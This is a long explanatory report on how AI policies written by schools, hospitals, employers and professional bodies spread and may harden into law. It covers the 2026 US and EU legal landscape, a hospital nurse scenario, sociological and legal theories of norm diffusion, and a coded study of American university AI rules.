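# How AI policies at schools, hospitals and employers shape norms before law

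## What an institutional AI policy is and what gives it force

An institutional AI policy is a rule or guideline that an organisation sets for how its staff, students, members or suppliers use artificial intelligence. For example, a school district might keep chatbots off its pupils' tablets, a hospital might allow only one approved program to draft clinical notes, and a law firm might forbid its associates to paste client files into a public website. Such policies multiplied after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, because students and office workers began using it within weeks and a school or hospital can write rules far faster than a legislature can pass a bill.

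For many people, an institution's policy is still the only AI rule addressed to them, though it may sit unread on an intranet. If enough institutions copy a rule, it can become a norm, a shared expectation about proper conduct that people follow partly because others do. Legislators may borrow the rule's wording, and a judge may look to it when deciding what a careful hospital would have done.

### Forms of policy and where each gets its force

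People use the word "policy" for documents of very different strength. A binding rule tells staff or students what they must or must not do and sets a consequence for breaking it. At work its force comes from the employment contract, under which an employee agrees to follow reasonable instructions. Most American employers can dismiss staff at will, so their employees can lose their jobs under even a vaguely worded AI rule. A British employee with enough service can challenge a dismissal as unfair, and it then matters whether the rule was clear and whether the employee knew of it.

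For students, the equivalent is the disciplinary code they accept when they enroll. Under *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the Constitution also requires American public schools to tell pupils the charge and hear their side before suspending them. A teacher who suspects that a chatbot wrote an essay therefore needs a rule to point to and some evidence.

A guideline is a recommendation with no penalty of its own, but it can acquire one when a teacher writes it into a syllabus or a manager judges work by it. Its usual weakness is vagueness. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, advises that AI ethics codes include "indicative actions", concrete examples of what compliance looks like. Without them, people define terms such as "reasonable" or "appropriate human control" to suit themselves, and the least demanding definition becomes the standard.

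A model policy is a template that an association, agency or law firm writes for many institutions to adopt or adapt. It binds nobody until an institution adopts it. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, which the government first released in 2019, is an early example from outside the United States. It offers organisations guidance on internal oversight, human involvement in decisions, operations and communication with the public.

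Accreditation standards apply to institutions rather than individuals. An accreditor is an outside body that certifies that a hospital or college meets set standards, and its power comes mostly from money. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, accepts accreditation by approved bodies as proof that a hospital meets most of its conditions for payment. American students can spend federal aid only at accredited colleges. If an accreditor asked to see an AI policy, an institution would probably produce one quickly, though it might write the policy mainly to satisfy the accreditor.

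Professional bodies also issue conduct opinions, which explain how existing duties apply to a new situation. The American Bar Association issued one on generative AI in 2024, based on lawyers' long-standing duties of competence and confidentiality. These opinions are advisory. They get their force from the licensing authority, which can discipline a lawyer, doctor or nurse under the underlying rule and may adopt the opinion's interpretation of it. Losing a licence is worse than losing a job because it also prevents the person from practising for other employers.

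Unlike all of these, a clause in a union contract cannot be rewritten by management alone. It is the only common form that restrains the institution on behalf of its workers. If an employer breaks a promise to consult before bringing in an AI tool, the union can file a grievance and, under most American contracts, take it to an arbitrator whose decision binds both sides.

Some policies work without threats because the institution controls the equipment. In September 2026, New York City announced a one-year halt to generative AI for its younger pupils. *New York bans AI in primary school, three months after Norway did* (Stan, 2026) describes the district as "removing software rather than issuing guidance". Institutions can also exert control before a tool is installed. A hospital, for example, can refuse to buy one unless the vendor promises not to train on patient records. Both kinds of control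 cover only the institution's own systems. They don't prevent people from using AI on their personal phones, which leaves room for shadow AI, the use of tools that the institution has not approved or does not know about.

Legal scholars class most of these documents as soft law. Brookings' *Soft law as a complement to AI regulation* uses law professor Gary Marchant's definition of soft law as frameworks that "set forth substantive expectations but are not directly enforceable by government", including professional guidelines and codes of conduct. A policy can meet this definition and still bind employees, because their employer can dismiss them for breaking it.

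Public school districts are harder to classify because they are themselves government bodies. A district can bind pupils and teachers, and courts hold it to constitutional limits that don't apply to private schools. But its AI policy is not a statute. No legislature voted on it, it applies only within the district, and the people who adopted it can withdraw it without the legislature's approval. This is true even of a large district such as New York, whose halt covers around 600,000 children. Some state legislatures have ordered districts to adopt AI policies, which makes having a policy a statutory duty but leaves much of the content to the district.

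### What "before law" means

Schools, hospitals and employers were already subject to laws that affect how they use AI when they wrote their AI rules. Privacy law governs medical and school records. An employer that rejects applicants because of their race breaks discrimination law whether a manager or a program sorted the applications. Negligence law requires people and institutions to take reasonable care, and it applies to a doctor who relies on software as it does to one who relies on a textbook. "Before law" therefore means before legislators have written laws specifically for AI.

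People disagree about how much existing law leaves uncovered. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the EU's AI statute, argues that existing legislation gives some protection but not enough, partly because it is often impossible to find out why a system reached a decision. A rejected job applicant may have a right not to suffer discrimination but no way to show that it happened. General law also tends to apply after the harm has occurred, and it seldom specifies which tools a school should allow.

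AI statutes usually divide responsibility between developers and deployers. A developer, which EU law calls a provider, is the company that builds and trains a system. A deployer is an organisation that uses a system somebody else built, as schools, hospitals and most employers do. Much of the recent legislation concerns developers, and a statute about how a company must test its largest model leaves open what a teacher may do with the finished product. An institution's policy can therefore be ahead of the law on one question and behind it on another.

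### AI statutes in December 2026

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious bills on 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The states have been more active. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that 29 states had enacted 109 AI laws that year by 1 July. On the same date in 2025, the count was 121 laws in 39 states, and it reached 159 laws by the end of December. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), an advocacy institute, cites a tracker with a lower count for 2025. It found 136 enacted laws out of 1,136 bills, of which only 26 directly regulated AI companies. The trackers presumably use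 different definitions of "AI law", so the totals are rough.

Fourteen of the laws that Brennen counted deal with companion chatbots, and at least six restrict how health insurers use AI. California, New York and Illinois have enacted oversight of frontier developers, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). But the kind of law that would have affected employers and colleges most has been cut back. Colorado's 2024 act placed duties on both developers and deployers of systems for services such as student admissions and the selection of job candidates. In May 2026 the state replaced it with a narrower law centered on notice, and Brennen describes the year as a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination.

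Federal officials have spent the same year trying to limit state AI laws. President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on 11 December 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes the order and the federal actions that followed. The order told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, sought comment on a statement that federal law already displaces a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict.

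None of these steps is a statute, which is the core objection of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group that has contested each one. Federal law overrides state law when Congress has legislated or when an agency acts within powers Congress gave it, and a president's order to his own officials meets neither condition. The commission's theory is harder to dismiss because it rests on an existing statute, but no court had ruled on it by late November.

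The Justice Department has also gone to court. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's act on 9 April 2026, and the department joined the suit later that month, objecting that such laws "force AI models to produce false results or promote ideological bias" (Justice Department, 2026). PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, reported that the federal government had never before joined a case against a state AI law. Colorado rewrote the act before any judge ruled. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the department backed xAI again in August, this time against a Minnesota ban on "nudify" tools, which make fake nude images of real people. That filing seems to conflict with a White House assurance, reported in Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), that it would not go after state laws protecting consumers and children.

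It is hard to say how much the pressure has achieved. Fewer states had passed AI laws by July than a year earlier, and those that did tended to choose child safety and data centres, two subjects the order named as safe. Brennen thinks the order may have shaped that choice but finds no simple pattern by party or by the broadband money at stake. Nearly every state in session in 2026 still introduced AI legislation, according to Jones (2026) in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, a release from a technology trade association that dislikes the trend.

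The mood in Congress has moved the other way. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a June House draft by the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. Their FRONTIER Act would have barred states from placing new obligations on developers in three areas, while leaving state rules for deployers and users alone. Trahan's November revision lets any more protective state law stand. Even the versions that restricted states most were aimed at laws about building AI, not at a hospital's instructions to its own nurses.

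The European Union has a comprehensive statute, the AI Act of 2024, but the parts that matter most to schools and employers do not yet apply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, gives the current timetable. Bans on certain practices, including emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, have applied since February 2025. Most other rules took effect on 2 August 2026. An amendment adopted in mid-2026 postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems. The rules for uses such as exam scoring and CV sorting now start on 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI inside regulated products, such as surgical robots, start on 2 August 2028.

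The delay was partly because the technical standards were not ready. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one standard by October 2026. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the amendment was mostly cosmetic and only gave Brussels more time. Some duties on deployers kept their date. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) notes that banks still had to tell customers about chatbots from August. Even in full effect, the act will leave schools much to decide for themselves because, as Stan points out, it regulates AI used on pupils but not pupils' own use of AI.

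### A nurse, a patient's note and a chatbot

Suppose a nurse in an American hospital copies a patient's note into a free chatbot on a personal phone and asks for a plain-language summary to send home with the family.

The employer's rule is the most specific and applies most directly. A typical hospital policy would forbid putting patient information into any tool the hospital has not approved, and the nurse could be warned or dismissed for breaking it. The hospital may have blocked the chatbot on its own computers, but that does not prevent its use on a phone. If the hospital had bought a similar tool and signed a suitable contract with the vendor, the same request might have been routine.

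The profession's rule is older and more general. The American Nurses Association's code of ethics has included a duty to protect patients' privacy since long before chatbots existed. The state nursing board, not the association, can take away a nurse's licence, usually under a rule on confidentiality or unprofessional conduct.

The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, requires them to protect health information. Its inspectors can ask what a hospital's policy is and whether staff follow it. A bad answer puts the hospital's accreditation at risk, so managers have a reason to care how one nurse uses a phone, even though the Commission would never deal with that nurse.

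The last layer is government, mostly through general law. HIPAA, the federal health-privacy statute, normally lets a hospital pass identifiable records to a software company only under a contract that binds the company to protect them, and a personal chatbot account comes with no such contract. HIPAA's rules also require the hospital to write privacy policies, train its staff in them and penalise those who break them, so federal law backs the employer's rule. State law may add a medical-confidentiality statute and the possibility of a negligence suit, in which the hospital's own policy could become evidence of the standard of care, the level of caution a court expects. Law written for AI barely applies to the episode. A California statute in force since 2025 requires clinical messages to patients to carry a notice if generative AI wrote them, but it covers sending the summary, not pasting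 the note, and it exempts messages that a licensed professional has read and reviewed.

If the nurse first removes the name, the dates and everything else that could identify the patient, thoroughly enough to meet HIPAA's test, HIPAA no longer applies. But if the hospital's policy bans unapproved tools for all clinical work, the nurse has still broken it, and it may be the only rule left that forbids the act. HIPAA also does not require anyone to check whether the chatbot got the dose right, while a hospital policy can. In these cases the institution is making rules ahead of the law, not just passing the law on to its staff.

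The layers are arranged differently in other countries. In England, the Nursing and Midwifery Council both writes the professional code and can strike a nurse off the register, and a public regulator, the Care Quality Commission, inspects hospitals. Data-protection law takes HIPAA's place. The employer's rule would look much the same.

On paper, then, the nurse's position is fairly clear, but in a real hospital four questions remain. The first is what the policy requires, and whether the hospital across town requires the same. The second is where the wording came from, which could be a template, a neighbouring institution, an insurer or the hospital's own bad experience. The third is whether the policy binds in practice, which depends on whether the nurse had ever seen it and whether seeing it would have kept the note out of the chatbot. The fourth is whether a legislature or court will eventually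 adopt the hospital's rule as law. Researchers can answer only the first question from policy texts. For the others they need adoption records, studies of what people do, and the histories of particular statutes and lawsuits.

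## Theories of how private rules become norms and law

Whoever wrote the hospital rule that the nurse broke probably looked at other hospitals' rules, and a judge or legislator may one day borrow from this one. Sociologists and lawyers had theories about both steps long before organisations needed chatbot policies. Institutional isomorphism and the threshold model concern how a practice spreads between organisations. Soft-law theory and legal endogeneity concern how legislators and judges treat a practice that has already spread. American scholars developed all four, mostly from American cases, and only the soft-law theorists have written much about AI. Each theory makes predictions that the record of AI policies could prove wrong.

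### Why organisations in one field grow alike

In *The iron cage revisited*, first published in 1983, the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell (2000) ask why organisations of the same kind look so similar. Max Weber had thought that the modern state and market competition drove organisations towards bureaucracy. DiMaggio and Powell contend that the state and the professions now drive this process instead of the market.

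The process begins when organisations form a field, meaning they deal with one another and with the same suppliers, customers and regulators. American hospitals, for example, form a field with their insurers, accreditors and software vendors. As the members interact more, they come to see themselves as part of a common enterprise and start to watch each other. Managers who try to improve their own organisation then tend to make it more like the others. This convergence, called isomorphism, can happen in three ways.

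Coercive isomorphism occurs when an organisation adopts a practice because a body it depends on, such as a funder or a government, demands or expects it. A school district that relies on state money will probably follow the state education department's template for an AI policy. Mimetic isomorphism occurs when managers who can't tell what works copy an organisation that seems to be doing well. A small college might take its chatbot rules from a famous university. Normative isomorphism occurs when members of a profession who trained in the same programmes and go to the same conferences take the same ideas of good practice to different employers. Two hospital privacy officers could write nearly the same rule without either having read the other's.

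A practice can spread in all three ways even if it doesn't work. DiMaggio and Powell expect organisations to become more alike even without evidence that this makes them more efficient, because an organisation that looks proper can more easily get money, staff and approval.

*The Iron Cage Revisited* (Powell, 2023), a lecture looking back on the article, limits the theory to well-structured fields where competition alone does not decide which organisations survive. The organisations must also share a regulator, lack a clear measure of success, or employ members of active professions. State schools and universities easily meet these conditions, but employers as a whole do not, since a bank and a bakery hardly belong to the same field. The theory therefore implies that AI policies will converge more among schools than among employers, except where the employers are in the same industry.

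DiMaggio and Powell also offered testable hypotheses. They predicted that the more an organisation depends on another, the more it will come to resemble it, and that the less certain managers are about what works, the more they will copy organisations they think successful. If districts that rely on one state agency had policies no more alike than districts that raise most of their own money, that would be evidence against the coercive part of the theory. Similar wording alone is weak evidence of copying. American hospitals all have to obey HIPAA, and many buy the same records software, so their rules would overlap even if no hospital looked at another. Researchers who test the theory on university AI policies also have to separate copying from common causes.

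Heugens and Lander (2007), in *Testing the Strength of the Iron Cage*, pooled the statistical results of many studies that had tested the theory on older practices. They found strong support for mimetic pressure but only mixed support for coercive and normative pressure. This is a little surprising, because a government order seems a more obvious reason to change than a neighbour's example. Organisations that conformed also tended to gain symbolic benefits, such as a better reputation, rather than substantive ones, such as better financial results. If AI policies follow the pattern, a university could win praise for its policy without changing how its students behave.

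Organisations do not always converge, even where the theory expects them to. In a random sample of Australian employers, non-profit organisations resembled one another surprisingly little. Health care organisations were more alike, whether or not they were run for profit, which suggests that industry matters more than legal form.

Powell himself complains that coercive isomorphism sounds much like the older idea of resource dependence, and that the article's theory has no good explanation for how an established practice ends. DiMaggio and Powell also give no way to predict which pressure will prevail when two conflict. For example, a hospital's lawyers might want to ban chatbots while its doctors' professional association publishes advice on using them well.

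### Thresholds and norm cascades

Isomorphism is a theory about pressures and doesn't predict how far a practice will spread. In the 1990s the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the term "norm cascade" for a rapid shift in which each new follower of a norm makes it easier for the next person to follow. Granovetter had already worked out the mathematics in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) for choices with two options, such as whether to join a riot or a strike, where what each person stands to gain or lose depends on how many others have joined.

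A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person does. At that point, the benefits of joining start to outweigh the drawbacks. Someone with a threshold of 0 acts without waiting for anyone, and someone with a threshold of 5 waits for five others.

Granovetter's example was a crowd of 100, but the same reasoning applies to ten school districts deciding whether to adopt an AI policy. Each district has a threshold, which is the number of other districts that must adopt a policy before it will. If the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the district with threshold 0 adopts first, the district with threshold 1 follows, and then the district with threshold 2. After ten rounds, all ten have a policy. If the district with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only the first district would adopt, because every other district would need at least two examples.

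| Round | Districts with a policy, thresholds 0, 1, 2, 3 … 9 | Districts with a policy, thresholds 0, 2, 2, 3 … 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 |

The average threshold is 4.5 in one group and 4.6 in the other, so a survey of superintendents' attitudes would show almost no difference between the groups. In general, adoption follows the rule r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), where r(t) is the share of the group that has adopted by round t and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. The spread stops when F(r) = r, because another round would add nobody.

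Outside pressure can restart adoption in the stalled group. Suppose the state orders the most reluctant district, the one with threshold 9, to adopt a policy. There are now two adopters, enough for both districts with threshold 2 to follow. Eight districts then adopt voluntarily, as the count rises from two to four, then to six, eight and ten.

The same fragility appears when thresholds are not evenly spaced. Granovetter also considered 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. About six people end up taking part if the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the thresholds vary, is just under 12.2, but nearly everyone does if it is just over 12.2. Real groups may be steadier. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that, in this model, a small amount of randomness in what individuals do makes the outcome less sensitive to the exact thresholds, and so easier to predict.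 For example, if adoption would otherwise stall because no remaining district's threshold has been met, a district that adopts a policy on a whim can get it moving again.

A count of policies is therefore poor evidence of what people believe. People in a state where every district restricts chatbots may hold nearly the same opinions as people in a state where only one does. Granovetter distinguished thresholds from norms. He cited interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom did not think stealing cars was right but joined in because they would have lost status by refusing. Similarly, an AI ban could spread without becoming a norm in the full sense if few administrators think it sensible but they adopt it so that their district isn't the last without one.

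The model fails where people don't react to each other. Weber's example was a street full of people who put up their umbrellas when it starts to rain. Similarly, the release of ChatGPT reached every school at about the same time, and a rush of policies soon afterwards could be thousands of separate reactions to it. If the policies spread by cascade instead, districts would adopt them sooner after their neighbours did than after equally similar districts elsewhere did, and policies that neighbours could see would have more effect than policies on a closed intranet. Granovetter adds that when people conceal what they have done, others may not act even though their thresholds have already been met, because nobody knows how many people have acted.

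The model is hard to test because thresholds are hard to observe in advance. A researcher can infer them from the order in which districts adopted, but then the model is guaranteed to fit. A fair test would estimate thresholds in some places and predict the outcome in others. Granovetter describes one such test, by David Dozier, on the adoption of family planning in 23 Korean villages. Dozier used 18 villages to learn which characteristics of women went with low thresholds, then predicted what happened in the other five. When those characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, the model did worse than ordinary statistical methods. When they explained more than half, it did far better, although nobody could have measured some of the characteristics beforehand. A cascade model of AI policies would need similarly good data on what makes a district cautious.

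### Soft law that hardens

Both theories treat legislatures only as a source of pressure. Soft-law theorists start from the fact that legislatures move slowly, and ask what happens to the guidelines that organisations write in the meantime.

Gary Marchant argues that AI develops far faster than any traditional regulatory system can follow. Brookings, which relies on that argument, adds that an American agency often needs more than a year to finalize a proposed rule, and that no set of agencies could write detailed rules for every use of AI. Companies, professions and public bodies therefore write soft law to fill the gap. They can revise it quickly and apply it across borders because it isn't tied to any jurisdiction. Legislators can then base statutes on the rules that have worked in practice and avoid locking in a requirement that the next product makes obsolete.

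The path from soft rule to law depends on somebody finding out whether the rule works, which is impossible if nobody implements it. Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, by Marchant and Carlos Gutierrez, describes a database of 634 AI soft-law programmes published between 2001 and 2019, 36 per cent of them created by governments. Only about 30 per cent of the programmes publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation, such as a committee, an indicator or an internal procedure. Gutierrez and Marchant call the lack of enforcement soft law's main weakness and say that soft law depends on getting the incentives right. Their database predates ChatGPT and consists largely of general principles and standards, so the share could be higher among hospital policies, which managers can enforce through employment contracts.

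Adam Thierer, writing in 2022 for the Technology Liberation Front, a blog that opposes most technology regulation, cites a survey of 84 ethical frameworks that converged on five principles, including transparency, fairness and privacy. Thierer takes this consistency as good news. DiMaggio and Powell would also expect it from organisations that had copied each other without testing anything, so the agreement doesn't show that the principles were tested.

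Some examples of private rules hardening into law are stronger than others. Brookings cites Wi-Fi, for which an engineering association developed a faster standard. In April 2020 the Federal Communications Commission opened new radio spectrum to Wi-Fi, partly so that people could benefit from that standard, but it did not make the standard mandatory. The National Electrical Code is a better example. A private fire-safety association writes it, most American states enforce some edition of it, and the association learns from fires which provisions fail.

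Soft law can also last for decades without leading to a federal statute. American companies have built up a profession of privacy officers, whose main association had more than 50,000 members by 2019, and Thierer credits them with spreading good practice. Yet Congress had failed for at least a dozen years to pass a general privacy law. Thierer presents this as proof that soft law is needed, but the private rules may also have made a federal law seem less urgent.

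Applied to AI, the theory predicts that legislators will favour rules with a record of results, and that rules that did badly in practice will drop out before they reach a statute. The theory would be wrong if legislators mostly enacted rules that nobody had evaluated, or passed over ones that had done well. A statute's resemblance to earlier guidelines would not show that the theory is right, because legal endogeneity also predicts a resemblance.

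### Legal endogeneity

The sociologist Lauren Edelman gave a less hopeful account, based on how American employers responded to civil rights law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not spell out how employers should comply. *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (Edelman 1990) argues that the new laws made arbitrary management look illegitimate, and that employers began to give non-union staff formal grievance procedures, under which an employee can complain and get a hearing, even though no statute required them. Large employers, those close to the public sphere and those with separate personnel departments were the most exposed to this pressure, which explained much of the difference in how quickly employers expanded such rights.

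In *The endogeneity of legal regulation*, Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger (1999) examine how courts came to accept grievance procedures as a sign of fair treatment. Personnel professionals told employers that these procedures would protect them from lawsuits, although judges had at first given them little reason to say so. The paper calls this claim a "rational myth", a plausible story about what sensible organisations do. Employers acted on it, and the procedures became common. Judges then started to treat them as a sign of fair treatment, partly because they looked like small courts. The advice was wrong at first and became correct because so many employers had followed it.

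The change shows in the Supreme Court's decisions on sexual harassment. In *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986), the Court held that having a grievance procedure the victim hadn't used did not by itself protect an employer from liability. Under *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*, both decided in 1998, an employer whose supervisor harasses an employee can defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the procedures it provided. The defence is not available if the supervisor has fired or demoted the victim, or taken similar action. The defence formally requires more than having a procedure, but it made grievance procedures, which employers had devised themselves, central to the law.

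Edelman and four colleagues later measured the trend in a 2011 study of 1,024 randomly sampled federal employment-discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They distinguished between judges mentioning an employer's procedure, treating it as relevant to whether the employer had discriminated, and deferring to it, which meant inferring fair treatment from its presence without asking whether it worked. Deference became more common over the period. It was most likely when the plaintiff had little clout and when the legal theory of the case required the judge to assess features of the organisation. Like most research on courts, the study is limited because most lawsuits settle or end without a written opinion. The sample therefore can't show how often someone dropped a good claim, or never brought it, because of a procedure.

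In legal endogeneity theory, organisations respond to a vague law by creating a visible procedure, professional advisers recommend it, and once it is in common use, judges accept it as compliance. The law's meaning is "endogenous", or produced from inside, because the organisations subject to the law help to produce it. The theory predicts that judges will defer more to a procedure as it becomes more common, however well or badly it works. The theory would be wrong if judges regularly asked for evidence of how a procedure operated and ruled against employers who had none.

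The theory requires a vague legal duty, which negligence and discrimination law supply for AI policies even where no AI statute exists. In the case Edelman studied, federal pressure for equality at work eased after 1980. Employers then adopted due-process procedures more slowly, but the general trend did not reverse. If AI policies follow the same pattern, the current federal campaign against state AI laws would slow the spread of workplace, school and hospital policies without eliminating those already in place.

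### Evidence that would separate the two theories

Suppose most hospitals start requiring a clinician to read and approve every note an AI program drafts, and ten years later a statute treats that approval as reasonable care. The statute's wording would fit either of two explanations. A soft-law theorist would say that the legislature learned the rule from hospitals, which had tried it and found that it worked. Edelman's followers would say that hospitals wanted a signature to show in court, and that legislators mistook the signature for care.

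The hospitals' records from before the statute would help distinguish the two accounts. If the soft-law account is right, someone should have measured how many errors the reviewers caught and changed the rule when they missed too many. If the only documents from those years are legal memos on liability, endogeneity looks more likely. It would help even more if hospitals had used different versions of the rule. Some might have required only a tick in a box, while others also had a second clinician recheck a sample of the notes. If the rechecking caught many more mistakes, but the legislature enacted the tick-box because it was the common practice, that would match the prediction of Edelman's theory.

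Researchers could also test this with court opinions, reusing the coding that Edelman and her colleagues applied to employment cases. They would distinguish judges who examine the practice, by asking how long reviewers spent on each note or how often they corrected one, from judges who defer to the hospital by noting that it had a review policy and moving on. Relevant cases can arise before there is an AI statute, because lawyers in negligence suits can already argue about what is customary in an industry. Legislatures can also write deference into a statute from the start instead of letting it develop slowly. Texas House Bill 149 does this by giving companies a defence if they substantially follow a recognised AI risk framework.

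The last kind of evidence is about whether a procedure helps the people it was meant to protect once the law has accepted it. For harassment procedures, this evidence is discouraging. In 2019 the sociologists Frank Dobbin and Alexandra Kalev published a study of 805 American companies over 32 years. They reasoned that, because women often leave a job after harassment, the number of women managers should rise after a programme that reduces it. The number fell after companies introduced grievance procedures, though it rose after they trained managers to spot trouble and step in. The measure is indirect, and a company may introduce a procedure because it already has a problem. Still, Edelman's account fits this case better, because the study appeared two decades after the Supreme Court had built its defence around such procedures, and it suggests that judges had accepted them without knowing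 whether they worked.

Soft law probably gets a real test where outsiders can see its failures, and becomes a form of self-protection where they can't. The electrical code and the grievance procedure both began as private practice and ended up in law, but a house fire is hard to hide, while harassment that nobody reports leaves no record. AI policies include both kinds of case. A hospital can compare an AI-drafted note with a recording of the visit and count the mistakes. A university has no comparable way to count the essays in which students used a chatbot without saying so, which makes it harder to learn whether a disclosure rule works.

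### The objection that elected bodies should decide

Even when a private rule works well, people can question whether the institution had the right to make it. Patients can't vote out a hospital's AI committee, and a job applicant rejected by a program has no say in the employer's policy on using such programs. Legislators debate in public, vote on the record and can be removed by voters, whereas institutions often draft their rules in private, with their own budgets and liability in mind. If those rules then shape a statute, the legislature ratifies terms that the regulated organisations chose. Under legal endogeneity, voters might not notice the change, because judges read the statute differently while its text stays the same.

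The objection is weaker for public schools and unionized employers, because voters elect most American school boards and union members usually vote on their contracts. It is strongest for private hospitals and non-union employers, whose rules bind or affect people who had no vote.

The usual reply is that legislatures are too slow. Thierer points out that Congress failed, session after session, to pass a federal law on driverless cars, even though members of both parties agreed that one was necessary. He also denies that soft law leaves the public unprotected, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, safety agencies can recall products, and injured people can sue. Slowness is a better criticism of Congress than of the states, which have continued to pass AI laws. The remedies Thierer lists mostly apply after someone has suffered harm.

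A second reply is that legislators don't know enough. *Levers of Power in the Field of AI* (Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues, 2025) draws on questionnaires given to twelve decision-makers in North America and Europe, including a senator who had been an entrepreneur. The senator wrote that with so many issues and conflicting views it would be "impossible to consider all of the important nuances" without help from interest groups. He asks each group who disagrees with it and discounts any that leaves out a major objection. One senator's habits prove little, but his answer supports both sides. He needs outside knowledge, but his way of getting it leaves the decision with someone the public can hold to account. The danger is that hospitals, universities and large employers can afford to send him experts, while their patients, students and job applicants mostly can't.

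Some governments deliberately rely on soft law. Gasser's *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field* lists the United Kingdom, India, Japan, Singapore and Switzerland as countries that had either regulated AI sector by sector or used guidelines and standards in place of binding law. Japan has since passed an AI statute, but it carries no penalties. The complaint that private rules bypass democracy is weaker where an elected government has openly chosen this approach than where a legislature has simply failed to act, because voters can object to the choice.

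Speed and expertise are arguments for letting institutions make rules first, but they don't show that those rules should become permanent. Brookings suggests that legislators set broad requirements, such as transparency, and people closer to the technology fill in the details. American states that require school districts to have an AI policy do something similar. Edelman's history suggests a risk in this arrangement. A law that requires a policy without saying what it must achieve is as vague as the Civil Rights Act was in 1964, and a district can comply just by writing a document. Legislators could reduce the risk by also requiring institutions to report results, such as how many AI errors their reviewers caught or how many cheating accusations they overturned on appeal.

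## What school and university policies say

Many universities and school districts post their AI rules online, so researchers can collect them in bulk and compare them. Researchers usually code the rules, which means sorting passages into categories and counting them. The counts show that institutions widely agree that teachers decide how students may use AI in their own courses, that students should disclose their AI use, and that nobody should paste confidential data into a chatbot. Institutions differ on whether students may use AI when the teacher has said nothing, and on whether disclosing the use makes it acceptable.

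### Nine rules at American universities

Mehreen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Wording Matters*, collected 694 documents from 101 highly ranked American universities. They included central policies, departmental pages and advice from teaching centres, but not individual instructors' syllabuses. Two researchers read 150 of the documents and found nine recurring rules for students. AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then searched the whole collection for those rules and marked 11,017 passages. A researcher checked 320 of these passages and found that 331 of the agents' 342 labels were right. Nobody checked how many passages the agents had missed.

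| Rule for students | Universities with the rule (of 101) | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| Check with the instructor before using AI | 101 | 2,508 |
| You answer for errors, bias or unethical content in AI output | 98 | 1,420 |
| Disclose any work that AI produced wholly or partly | 96 | 1,841 |
| All the work you submit must be your own | 93 | 831 |
| Never give an AI system sensitive or confidential information | 92 | 1,344 |
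| Do not use AI to generate content | 91 | 990 |
| Use AI only for specified purposes | 91 | 1,121 |
| Unacceptable use brings grade penalties or other academic consequences | 87 | 827 |
| Passing off AI content as your own is academic dishonesty | 77 | 329 |

A university counts towards a rule if even one passage in one document contains it, and some of these passages are sample syllabus statements that instructors can adopt or ignore. At least 81 of the universities must have both wording that forbids students to generate content with AI and wording that allows AI for particular tasks. The two can coexist because, for example, a teaching centre might offer one statement for a writing course and the other for a programming course. A given student may therefore be subject to only a few of the rules in the table.

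The median university had six documents on AI from four offices, so finding the relevant rules can take some work. Each office tends to write about its own job. Of the 31 IT departments with guidance, 30 warned about confidential data, while 17 of the 23 academic-integrity offices mentioned penalties. A student who read only the integrity office's page might learn the punishment for misusing AI but not what counts as misuse.

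Researchers can miss rules if they read only one policy per university. In *Beyond Detection*, Díaz, Linio and colleagues (2026) coded 91 university policies, 75 of them American, from a collection maintained by a teaching centre at Western University. Only 13 covered data protection, and only three dealt with checking AI output for errors. Mehreen and colleagues found similar rules on data protection at 92 universities and on checking for errors at 98. The two samples contain different universities, but much of the gap is probably because Díaz and colleagues coded one policy per university, while Mehreen and colleagues also searched the IT department's pages.

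### Wording and openness about AI use

Mehreen and colleagues also interviewed 20 instructors and 20 students at American universities. Each person chose three or four of the nine rules to discuss. Students were most wary of the rules that mention dishonesty or penalties. One student, discussing the rule against passing off AI content, said "I pretend not to use it". The student expected instructors to see those who disclosed AI use as lazy and give them lower marks. Another expected an instructor to grade such work more critically.

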